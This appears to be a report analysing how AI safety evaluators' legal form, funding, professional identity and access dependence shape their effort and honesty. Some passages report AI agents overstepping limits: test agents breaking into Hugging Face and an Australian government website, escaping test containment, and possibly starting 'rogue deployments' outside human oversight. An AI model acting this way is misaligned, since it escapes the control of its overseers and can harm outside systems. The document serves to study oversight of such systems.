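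The smaller loss seems more likely, because the repetitions support it and because a request for records leaves the evaluator free to choose its methods, whereas Falk and Kosfeld's principals restricted what the agent could do. Based on Schnedler and Vadovic's findings, the client should also ask every evaluator for the same records and put the request in the first draft of the contract, so that nobody sees it as a reaction to their conduct. OpenAI's playbook can serve as a list of what to ask for, since many evaluators already know it. An evaluator that helps write the list will probably mind it less.

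The client should also explain why it needs the records. A regulator has to defend its decisions to people who never met the evaluator, and if a problem the evaluator missed comes to light a year later, the evaluator will be glad to have a log of what it tried. Someone competent should then read the log and ask questions about it. It is useful to ask what the evaluator would have tried with another week, because this invites it to admit the limits of its work without accusing it of anything. Recording testers' screens or counting their hours on site would add little.

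### Experiments in which a mission raised effort

In the Besley and Ghatak model, agents who share the principal's mission work harder. This is difficult to confirm by comparing organisations, because people choose where they work. Jeffrey Carpenter and Erick Gong avoided this problem in *Motivating Agents* (2016) by randomly assigning participants to prepare letters for one of the two main campaigns in the 2012 American presidential election. They had asked participants about their political preferences weeks earlier. Those who worked for the candidate they preferred produced 72% more than those who worked for the opponent. Paying per letter raised output mainly among those working for the opponent.

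In the running example, a 72% difference would be the gap between an effort of 0.35 and one of 0.6. The gap between AI evaluators is probably smaller, because Carpenter and Gong's mismatched participants were helping a candidate they wanted to lose, while an evaluator mainly interested in deceptive models has no objection to finding a biological danger.

Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and Kelsey Jack (2014), in *No Margin, No Mission?*, tested whether recognition could motivate people as money does. A public health organisation in Zambia recruited hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka to sell condoms and talk to their customers about HIV. Some worked as volunteers, some kept 10% of each sale, and some kept 90%. A fourth group earned no money but got a salon display that gained a star with each sale. Over a year, this group sold about twice as many packs as any of the others. The stars raised sales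 most among the people who cared most about the cause, measured by how much they gave to an HIV charity.

Muhammad Yasir Khan's experiment with community health workers in Pakistan, *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, compared bonuses with reminders of the programme's purpose. The bonus rewarded one part of the job. Emphasising the mission improved performance on that part and on tasks that carried no bonus. This fits what economists call the multitasking problem, which MIT's 2017 teaching notes illustrate with teachers who, if paid for test results, drill for tests and neglect pupils' social skills.

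In all three experiments the researchers could count the work, as letters, packs of condoms or household visits. They needed the counts to measure the effect, and the participants may have worked harder because somebody was counting. The Zambian scheme also awarded its stars directly on the counts, so a client cannot copy it for an AI evaluation, which has no such measure.

The effect of the mission itself is the part that transfers to AI evaluation. Carpenter and Gong's matched participants did more without a bonus, and Khan's health workers improved even on tasks that earned them none. Khan's result is more useful here, since untested prompts and unread transcripts resemble those unrewarded tasks. But both kinds of work are simpler than evaluation, because a tester who tries harder may still not think of the right attack, while extra effort is enough to prepare more letters. Mission motivation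 should therefore lengthen the search more reliably than it improves the ideas.

### Whether professional identity keeps people honest

In the earlier formula, professional identity raises effort only up to the standard the profession sets, and a profession can have bad standards. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested this with 128 employees of a large international bank in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014). Each banker tossed a coin ten times in private, reported the results online, and could win $20 for each successful toss. Beforehand, half answered questions about their job, and the other half about everyday matters such as watching television.

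The bankers who had thought about television reported success in 51.6% of tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting. Those who had thought about their job reported 58.2%. Thinking about work had no such effect on people from other industries, and the researchers concluded that the culture of banking favoured dishonesty.

Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with a larger number of bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and reported in 2019 that the reminder did not make them significantly more dishonest. They suggested that the results differed because banking culture varies from place to place, but the original effect may also have been partly luck. Either way, asking people a few questions about their jobs does not reliably change how they behave.

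Clients should be equally sceptical of honesty pledges. A well-known 2012 paper claimed that people who sign a declaration of honesty before filling in a form report more truthfully than people who sign at the end. The same researchers failed to reproduce the effect in a larger study in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data. A pledge from an evaluator takes little effort and is probably harmless, but the client should not relax any other check because of it.

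Financial auditors provide better evidence, because they have an established profession and face a similar temptation to please whoever pays. Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer (2007) surveyed practising auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more willing to accept the client's preferred accounting treatment, while those who identified strongly with their profession were less willing. Eileen Taylor and Mary Curtis (2010) asked audit seniors how they would respond to a colleague's misconduct. A strong professional identity made them more likely to report it at first, but commitment to their firm determined whether they would persist if nothing was done.

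Both papers rely on what auditors said they would do, which is weaker evidence than their conduct, but the papers suggest two possible problems. Evaluators who spend weeks in a developer's offices may start to identify with the developer, and those who press an unwelcome finding will probably give up after the first attempt if their employer does not back them.

How an organisation pays its evaluators also matters. Knechel, Niemi and Zerni (2013) studied the pay of individual partners at the Swedish offices of the four largest accounting firms. Partners with larger client portfolios earned more, and audit failures could reduce a partner's pay. So an accounting firm can charge a fixed fee for an audit while the partner who signs it still gains from keeping the client. A client that commissions an AI evaluation for a flat fee should ask how the evaluating organisation pays the person in charge,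 because that person's pay isn't flat if their bonus depends on revenue from developers.

### How far AI evaluation has become a profession

AI evaluators have some of the institutions that support a professional identity, including a shared minimum standard, AEF-1. Apollo Research published its own norms on conflicts of interest and science communication in November 2025, and a framework for evaluations inside developers in September 2026. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) endorse a rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their close relatives own shares in it. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they test, much as American law has restricted financial auditors since 2002.

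Evaluators also face public criticism from people who know the field, as in *Frontier Lag* and the dispute over the backgrounds of METR's staff. This criticism sets standards in practice because evaluators don't want their own reports used as bad examples. But it applies only to what they publish, which excludes most confidential work.

AI evaluation has no body that decides who may practise. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations in the field, write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet. Some American states have begun to create them. California passed a law in September 2026 under which organisations can apply for official recognition by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, though developers don't have to hire a recognised organisation. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. From 2028, Illinois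 will require large developers to have annual audits by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent", but the law doesn't name an authority to judge competence.

A careless doctor or accountant can lose the right to practise, but a careless AI evaluator can at worst lose a client and find another. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would create a licence that the state could revoke, but only for organisations that choose to apply for one. In the identity formula, the threat of expulsion would increase the penalty for falling short of the standard, but there would still be no agreement on what the standard is. A licensing body that punished people for missing an unclear standard would mostly be punishing them for bad luck.

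The field's small size creates another problem. According to Kalkar and colleagues, qualified evaluators overlap heavily with the staff of frontier developers, and they cite researchers who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. An evaluator may care strongly about professional standards but have absorbed them from the people it is supposed to check. Its colleagues would then approve of work that an outsider would question. A client can protect itself by asking a specialist from another field, such as a penetration tester or a biosecurity laboratory, to read the evaluator's report.

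Kalkar and colleagues propose certifying individuals through proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do, and mixing some of the tests into routine work so that evaluators don't know which cases are real. This is attractive for AI evaluation because the client knows the right answer to each test, which it doesn't in ordinary engagements. Suppose a certifying body hides a harmless imitation of a dangerous ability in each of five models. An evaluator that works at an effort of 0.6 finds at least three 68% of the time, and one that works at 0.2 does so 6% of the time. A client would learn far more about an evaluator's effort from these five tests than from a decade without a disaster.

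Hidden tests may overstate an evaluator's normal performance, because planted abilities may be easier to find than natural ones and an evaluator that recognises a planted case will try harder than usual. Five hidden tests cost about as much as five real evaluations, so a body that serves many clients could afford them more easily than a single client. If every certified evaluator has to take the tests, nobody has reason to see them as an accusation.

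### Recognition and news of what happened

Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that praise increased people's motivation to do a task for its own sake, whereas most rewards reduced it. People who received positive feedback did more of the task in their free time, by 0.33 standard deviations, and reported more interest in it. Clients should therefore tell evaluators specifically what was good about their work, preferably after the report is final so that nobody can mistake the praise for pressure.

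Praising evaluators for finding dangers encourages false alarms, and praising them for being cooperative encourages silence. It is safer to praise work that an expert reader can check and that does not depend on the verdict, such as a new elicitation method that other teams have adopted, an honest list of what the evaluator did not test, or a correction like the one METR made to its estimate for GPT-5.4. The praise should preferably come from a regulator or from other evaluators. An evaluator that looks to a developer for approval is starting to develop the kind of identification that Bamber and Iyer found among auditors.

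Evaluators who care about the outcome work less when they expect nobody to use their findings, so hearing what happened to those findings matters most to them. A 2007 study by Adam Grant and colleagues found a large effect of this kind. Some employees raising scholarship money at a university call centre spent ten minutes with a student who had received a scholarship. A month later, they were spending more than twice as much time on the phone as before and bringing in more than twice as much money. The groups were small, and effects this large tend to shrink when others repeat the experiment, but the intervention costs almost nothing.

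The client can agree in the contract to tell evaluators what happened to their findings. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to document how they respond to each finding. The evaluator would then re-test the model, and any unresolved problem would stay visible in the record. A regulator could make this a condition for accepting the report, or a developer could agree to it voluntarily. The record has to include the findings the developer rejected and its reasons. If it lists only successes, evaluators who know of rejected findings will stop believing it, and their effort will fall as it would have without a record.

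If clients reported back to evaluators only about findings, evaluators would hear from them too rarely. In the running example, an evaluator with an effort of 0.6 finds a danger in only 6% of its evaluations, so the client has nothing to fix after the other 94%. The client can still tell the evaluator what it decided because of the clean report, for example that it released the model to the public without an extra filter. The evaluator then knows that people are relying on how hard it looked, which may be the best reason a client can give it to look just as hard at the next model.

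## Choosing between a nonprofit, a commercial tester and a mixed form

The calculations so far have treated the evaluator as one person who keeps whatever is left of the fee. Most evaluators are organisations, and their legal form decides who may keep the surplus. A company can pay it to its owners. A nonprofit may not pay it to anyone who controls the organisation, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. A public benefit corporation (PBC) commits itself to a public purpose in its charter but, like any other company, can pay the surplus to its owners.

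### Why the legal form could affect effort

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard argument for nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). One of his examples is a relief charity, whose donors pay to feed strangers in another country and never learn whether the food arrived. A company could deliver less than it promised and pay the difference to its shareholders. A nonprofit could also deliver less, but its managers would have little to gain, so a donor who cannot check has reason to prefer it. Hansmann called the buyer's problem "contract failure" and saw the nonprofit form as a response to it. A regulator that commissions an AI evaluation resembles the donor, because it pays on behalf of people who will never see the report, for work it cannot check.

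Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modeled this in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). They assume that people who run a nonprofit benefit from its surplus through perks such as shorter hours, better offices and pleasant travel, but that a perk is worth less to them than the same amount in cash.

Suppose the client in the running example pays a flat fee of $300,000. A thorough job, at an effort of 0.6, costs $180,000, and the minimum presentable job costs $20,000. An owner who does the minimum instead of a thorough job keeps the $160,000 difference. A nonprofit director can only spend it on perks, and if these are worth a quarter of their cost to the director, the gain is $40,000.

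The nonprofit director still gains by cutting corners, so one who cares nothing about the mission will do the minimum too. The legal form matters for a director who does care. An owner chooses *e* = θ / *c*, as in the earlier formula. If *d* is the value of a dollar's worth of perks, a nonprofit director chooses

*e* = θ / (*d* · *c*)

With *d* at one quarter, a director who values full detection at $150,000 supplies an effort of 0.6, while an owner has to value it at $600,000 to supply the same effort. The nonprofit form therefore multiplies the effect of motivation on effort, but it cannot produce effort without motivation.

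It also changes the effect of a higher fee. An owner who values full detection at $600,000 chooses an effort of 0.6 and keeps the remaining $120,000 of the fee. A nonprofit director who values it as much would rather spend that money on more testing than on perks, and reaches an effort of about 0.77 when the fee runs out. If the client paid $320,000, the director would reach 0.8. A higher flat fee buys more testing only when the surplus cannot leave the organisation and the person in charge cares about the work.

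In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, entrepreneurs choose the nonprofit form partly because buyers who expect better quality will pay more. Nonprofit status therefore does not prove that a founder is devoted to the mission. The founder may have chosen it for the higher price or the donations, although the form still weakens the temptation to cut quality afterwards.

A nonprofit can also get around the constraint by raising its managers' salaries, and tax authorities usually step in only when pay is plainly excessive. At an AI evaluator, the money is more likely to go to other research. A director who does the minimum for the client could spend the $160,000 on a project that she values at 80 cents on the dollar, which would be worth $128,000 to her. She might do this with a clear conscience, because the other project also serves the mission. A client can reduce the risk by asking for a separate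 account of what the nonprofit spent on the engagement.

### What a commercial tester can offer

Hansmann recognised that the non-distribution constraint has drawbacks. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so it grows slowly when demand rises, and its managers have less reason to keep costs down. These weaknesses matter in AI evaluation because models change every few months.

Suppose a reusable testing toolkit costs $1 million to build and cuts the cost of a thorough evaluation from $180,000 to $90,000. It pays for itself by the twelfth evaluation. A company with investors can build it before it has any clients, while a nonprofit has to find a donor first. A company can also offer recruits shares, as AI developers do.

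The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how a shortage of staff can weaken an investigation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit did the work in six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. More staff would have helped, but OpenAI controlled the number of days, so a large firm would also have had only six.

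Existing firms also have staff with relevant experience. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who led the auditing paper discussed earlier, thinks accounting and testing firms could move into AI auditing. Few people have both the technical and governance skills, and developers often hire those who do, so Brundage proposes building teams from audit firms, penetration testers, safety nonprofits and universities.

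The best theoretical argument for a commercial tester is reputation. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that large audit firms have more to lose from a bad audit, because exposure with one client could cost them the others. In the auditing model, effort equals the chance of exposure times the loss, divided by $10 million. If an evaluator has one client worth $4 million and a 5% chance of having a miss exposed, the formula gives 0.02, so the evaluator does the minimum. If it has twenty such clients and would lose them all, the formula gives 0.4.

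The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 only partly supports this argument. Andersen had tens of thousands of employees and lost nearly all its business after its client Enron failed, so the penalty was real. But the threat of that penalty had not kept the Enron audit honest, probably because the partners in charge gained from that one client while the whole firm carried the risk. The argument also assumes that other clients want careful testing. Developers looking for an easy report might not leave a tester that had missed something.

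### What happens in nursing homes and hospitals

Economists and doctors have compared nonprofits and companies most often in health care, where patients also struggle to judge what they are getting. Nursing homes are a particularly close parallel, because many residents are too frail to complain and their families see only part of the care.

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies published between 1965 and 2003. All statistically significant comparisons favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The other studies had mixed results or found no clear difference. In the pooled data, nonprofit homes had 11% more staff or better-qualified staff, and their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers, which develop when bedridden people aren't turned often enough. Nonprofits also used physical restraints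 less and had fewer deficiencies in government inspections, but chance could explain those two differences.

These differences are consistent but much smaller than the theory suggested. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, if nonprofit directors and commercial owners care equally about residents, 11% more effort in nonprofit homes means that a dollar of perks is worth about 90 cents. With *d* at 0.9, the nonprofit director in the example gains $144,000 by doing the minimum, nearly as much as the owner. If the owner's effort were 0.5, the nonprofit director's would be about 0.56.

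The calculation may understate the difference for AI evaluation, because inspectors can count a home's nurses but not an evaluator's ideas for attacking a model. Shin-Yi Chou's *Asymmetric information, ownership and quality of care* (2002) offers some evidence for this. Chou compared American nursing home residents whose spouse or child visited them soon after admission with those who had no such visitor. As Hansmann's argument predicts, for-profit homes did worse on some health outcomes mainly among the residents without visitors, whose care nobody from outside was checking.

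Families also choose nursing homes, so the residents of nonprofit and for-profit homes may differ from the start. David Grabowski and colleagues accounted for this in 2013 by using the distance from where patients lived to the nearest home of each kind, which affects where patients go but should not affect how ill they are. Patients who went to nonprofits after a hospital stay returned to hospital less often within 30 days and recovered more of their mobility. So differences between patients do not seem to explain the whole quality gap.

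Companies also differ in how soon their investors expect a return. Private equity firms usually aim to resell the companies they buy at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta et al., 2024) found that private equity ownership of American nursing homes raised the death rate of short-stay patients by about 11%, and that nurse staffing fell. This suggests that an AI client should ask whether an evaluator has investors and, if so, how soon they expect their money back.

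Some nonprofits behave much like companies. Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) studied a Californian programme that paid hospitals extra for treating many poor patients. Private nonprofit hospitals sought the newly profitable patients as eagerly as for-profit hospitals did, and both kept much of the money as financial assets. Public hospitals responded less, because local governments took the extra income. Duggan concluded that the managers of private nonprofits were no more altruistic than those of for-profit hospitals.

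Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner (2004) studied how hospitals reported diagnoses, a closer parallel to an evaluator's temptation to adjust a verdict. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays more for some types of pneumonia than others. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of pneumonia cases that hospitals put in the best-paid category rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofits, 23 points at for-profit hospitals and 37 points at hospitals that changed from nonprofit to for-profit. Buyers may have picked hospitals that had room to raise their billing, so conversion may not explain the whole increase. The hospitals also earned more for each exaggerated diagnosis, whereas an evaluator on a flat fee earns nothing extra for a particular verdict.

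Together, the studies give a client a modest reason to prefer a nonprofit when all else is equal. A difference of about a tenth in effort is small compared with the difference between a motivated and an indifferent director, or between a skilled and an ordinary team.

### The evaluators in late 2026

Five organisations show how differently AI evaluators now combine these features.

METR is the clearest example of a nonprofit evaluator. It relies mainly on donations, including some from the UK AI Security Institute, so a government evaluator already helps fund a nonprofit one. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the EU.

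METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. This weakens the argument that a nonprofit cannot raise capital, at least for an organisation with METR's reputation. METR's staff can gain little by testing less, apart from time for other research. In an organisation with many interesting research projects, the loss of testing effort to those projects may matter more than any perk.

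Apollo Research began as a project inside a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that gives a new project a legal home, and became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its safety research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also said that safety research needed to grow a great deal to keep up with the risks, which would be easier as a PBC. Finally, it expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

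The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round, with Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and several others. The money supports a separate product arm, while philanthropy still pays for some of the research and the governance work. The company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside firm. Paying for it respects the non-distribution constraint, because the nonprofit's assets would otherwise have passed to the company's owners for nothing. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining money on its original mission.

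Apollo has tried to restore part of the constraint by reserving the third and sixth board seats for mission directors, who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. When Apollo announced this, the board had three members, and the only mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. One director in three can object to a strategy, such as a sale to a developer, and resign publicly if the others go ahead, but he has no practical way to notice that a team stopped testing a week early.

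The product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents, and Apollo said it would first approach companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. *About Apollo* states that Apollo Research ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025, so some of its best potential customers are developers whose models it tests. Kalkar and colleagues support a rule that would stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they test. The rule does not mention products, but the same worry applies to selling them.

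Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) also reports a change in priorities. Its research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, now focuses on whether future models will scheme, and evaluations come second. The update gives a scientific reason for this, that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do, and still calls evaluation campaigns central to the agenda. It is therefore not evidence that investors pushed evaluation aside. Apollo has also kept winning evaluation work, and according to Mowshowitz it is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months.

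Irregular is an ordinary commercial tester that specialises in security, including how well models can attack computer systems. It has tested models for OpenAI and other developers, and in 2025 it raised $80 million in a round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Its owners keep whatever it saves on a test, so the temptation to cut effort is limited by the value of its reputation among developers and security specialists, not by its legal form. Security is also the part of the field where results are easiest to confirm, because a model that breaks into a test network has demonstrated the ability.

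Investors in a commercial tester expect to sell their shares one day, and a developer is a natural buyer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal suggests good motives, but the sum is thousands of times larger than anything a tester could save by doing less work on a single evaluation, and another founder might write reports with such a buyer in mind. A nonprofit can also sell its assets, as Apollo's did, but its managers cannot keep the proceeds.

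The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. Its staff earn no more by testing less, and it doesn't need developers' fees. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) that public employees have weak incentives both to cut quality and to find better methods, because they do not own the results of either. Public employment therefore suits testing better when the danger is corner-cutting than when success depends on invention. The institute can partly make up for the weak incentive to invent by hiring people who care about the subject and by drawing on government specialists in weapons and cyber defence.

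The UK institute's mission also depends on ministers. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on threats such as weapons and crime, and would not look at bias. This made the institute a worse match for staff who had joined to study bias.

The newest arrangement is the evaluation practice that Anthropic is setting up with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced it in September. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the work, which covers tests of the models, their alignment and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Together that averages at least $400 million a year, far more than METR's fundraising, though it is only an expectation. The partnership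 with Faculty was still at an early stage a month after the announcement, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, although Anthropic believes the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The arrangement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. If it does, Accenture may become the first evaluator with enough clients for DeAngelo's argument to apply.

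But evaluation is a small part of the two companies' business together. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture offers its clients ready-made teams of Claude experts and a security product it developed with Anthropic. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet.

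The wider business can easily matter more than the fee. Suppose, with invented figures, that this business earns Accenture $50 million a year and that a harsh report has a 2% chance of ending it. The expected loss in the first year alone is $1 million, more than six times the $160,000 an owner can gain by skimping on a test. Accenture is also so large that the person who runs an evaluation may gain or lose little from its result. How carefully that person works would then depend on how Accenture pays its managers and how much Faculty's specialists care about the work.

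The table applies the $300,000 example to the five organisations.

| Evaluator | Form | Main income for evaluation | Who gains if it does the minimum | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations | Managers, through perks worth $40,000 to $144,000, or its other research | Non-distribution constraint, published work, donors |
| Apollo Research | PBC | Developers, investors and philanthropy | Shareholders, up to $160,000 | Charter, mission directors, standing among researchers |
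| Irregular | Company | Fees and investors | Shareholders, up to $160,000 | Reputation, findings that others can confirm |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Taxes | Nobody in cash, though staff have an easier time | Civil service rules, ministers, Parliament |
| Accenture's practice | Part of a listed company | Payments from Anthropic and its own investment | Accenture, up to $160,000, plus the goodwill of a business partner | Reputation with many clients |

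The figures show how large the temptation is, but they don't estimate how anyone behaves. Only METR's row uses the perks calculation, with a range from the quarter in the invented example to the 90 cents from the nursing homes.

### The incidents in which test agents reached real systems

A client may want to judge the forms by what went wrong in 2026. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test. ITPro reports that other admissions of model misbehavior followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California has since sued OpenAI. California's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control," though no court has yet tested that count.

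OpenAI is a commercial company, and staff from METR, a nonprofit, helped investigate what OpenAI's agents had done. We cannot conclude from these incidents that companies test carelessly and nonprofits test well.

An evaluator has to contain the agents it tests and draw out their abilities. Drawing out their abilities well gives the agents more chances to expose a weakness in containment. Suppose a thorough evaluator gives its agents good tools and long runs, so that they try to leave the test environment in 20% of tests, and its barriers fail in 5% of those attempts. Agents then escape in 1% of its tests. A lazy evaluator runs short tests with poor tools, so its agents try to leave in only 2% of tests, but half of these attempts succeed because it also neglected the barriers. Agents escape in 1% of its tests too, so an escape does not help the client tell which evaluator is diligent.

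The number of incidents also depends on the number of tests. Developers run far more agents than an evaluator with a few weeks of access, so they would have more incidents even if their precautions were equally good. An organisation that keeps detailed records will discover incidents that others miss, and one that reports them promptly will look worse than one that keeps quiet. Any comparison of legal forms would need the number of incidents per comparable test and some assurance that every organisation had looked equally hard for escapes.

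Nonprofits have security problems too. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and that attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes no attacker reached sensitive information. These were outside attacks, not escapes by test agents, but they show that a nonprofit evaluator needs the same professional security as a company and must find donors to pay for it.

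Although a client cannot check a tester's effort, it can have an independent engineer check containment before a test begins. The engineer can inspect the barriers, check that someone will be watching while the agents run, and confirm who will warn outsiders if an agent gets through. These safeguards belong among the contract's documented minimum requirements, whatever kind of organisation does the testing.

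### Matching the form to the job

The harder it is for the client to check the work, the more the tester's legal form matters. In a confirmation job, the client can have someone repeat a sample of the tests and compare the results. A commercial tester with good tools will probably do such a job faster and more cheaply, and has little room to cut corners. Security tests with a demonstrable result also suit a commercial tester, provided the client treats a failure to break in as only weak evidence that the system is secure.

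In an open-ended search for dangers, by contrast, the client wants the evaluator to keep looking after it has produced a respectable report, and nobody can tell afterwards whether it did. This favors a nonprofit or a government institute, especially if the client can check nothing at all. The size of the advantage depends on *d*. If *d* is 0.25, a commercial owner who cares as much as the nonprofit's director would need costs only a quarter as high to supply the same effort. If *d* is 0.9, costs 10% lower would be enough. The nursing-home evidence makes 0.9 the more plausible value, so a commercial tester whose staff are clearly better at elicitation can be the right choice even for a search.

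The client should look at an evaluator's people before its legal form. A public benefit corporation whose founders have worried about a danger for years may search harder for it than a nonprofit that took on the subject because a donor offered money. The legal form matters more when the client knows little about the people, or when the engagement will last longer than they are likely to stay.

A client can also divide the work. A nonprofit or government institute could decide what to look for, read the unclear transcripts and write the report, while a commercial firm supplied the engineers and ran the large batches of tests. The firm's part is easier to specify and check, and the nonprofit would have no reason to hide the firm's mistakes unless it had chosen the firm itself. One organisation needs to be responsible for the conclusion. Otherwise each partner can assume that the other has covered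 the difficult parts, the same problem that arises with two evaluators who both care about the outcome.

With a mixed form such as Apollo's, the charter matters less than the details of ownership, business ties and oversight. The client can ask whether the testers own shares, whether the developer is buying or considering the evaluator's product, who chooses the next mission director, and whether the mission directors may read the full record of an evaluation, including drafts. It can also require in the contract that the evaluator disclose any developer's offer to buy or invest in the evaluator, from signing until some time after the report appears.

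## Checking what the evaluator still depends on under a flat fee

An evaluator on a flat fee earns the same whatever its report concludes. But it may hope the developer will hire it again, and it may need access to the developer's models, free tokens or a donor's approval. The contract usually mentions none of these, so the client has to ask about them separately, whichever kind of organisation it has chosen.

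### How the need for access changes a report

Access dependence means that an evaluator needs the developer's continued goodwill to get access to the developer's models and information. It affects motivated evaluators as well as selfish ones, because an evaluator that wants to find dangers cannot look for them without the models.

If donors cover its costs and what it could earn elsewhere, the evaluator that values full detection at $600,000 and works at an effort of 0.6 is left with satisfaction worth $360,000 from each evaluation. If it expects one evaluation a year and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, its future access is worth $3.24 million. It values each danger it finds at $6 million, which is more than its future access is worth, so it will report a danger it is sure of even when the developer is certain to shut it out afterwards.

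The evaluator behaves differently when it is unsure. A warning with a 10% chance of being right is worth only $600,000 to it, so it will leave the warning out if the expected cost of losing access is higher.

| How much the warning raises the chance of losing access | Least likely danger that the evaluator still reports |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 2.7% |
| 20 percentage points | 11% |
| 50 percentage points | 27% |
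| 100 percentage points | 54% |

A client that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm wants to hear about any danger that is more than 10% likely. It will not hear about some of these dangers if a warning raises the evaluator's chance of losing access by about 19 percentage points or more. A purely self-interested evaluator on a flat fee gains nothing from reporting a danger, so even a tiny risk to its future work gives it a reason to keep quiet.

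Dependence on access should therefore rarely lead a motivated evaluator to suppress a clear discovery. It should mostly affect doubtful warnings, tone and emphasis, which are hardest for outsiders to check.

### What METR admitted in its Frontier Risk Report

METR is the best case to examine because it has almost completely removed its financial dependence on developers. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. However, it still depends on the companies to give it access.

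In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

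METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, also describes choices that METR attributes partly to its need for strong working relationships with developers. Any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, until the company approved the release of its non-public information. Companies could remove or anonymise such information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

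METR stands by its conclusions and says the unflattering claims it dropped were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though some earlier agreements required METR to submit its reports for approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response. METR calls the pilot an excellent step forward but says future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

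Much of this defence is convincing. An evaluator that wanted to hide its compromises would not have listed them, and dropping a weak claim is often good practice. But METR decided which claims were weak and which redactions mattered, and nobody outside can repeat those judgements without the missing material. The calculation above also gives reason to worry about decisions of this kind.

The right to leave silently is harder to defend. Suppose one company in five monitors its agents badly, and half of those bad monitors withdraw after seeing what the evaluator found. Only one in nine of the remaining companies has bad monitoring, so the industry looks better than it is. All four companies that METR names stayed, but under these terms a reader could not have known whether a fifth had started and left.

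METR has also publicly contradicted a developer. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. This is milder than saying that the risk is high, but METR later received the deepest access that Anthropic gives any evaluator, so this criticism at least did not end the relationship.

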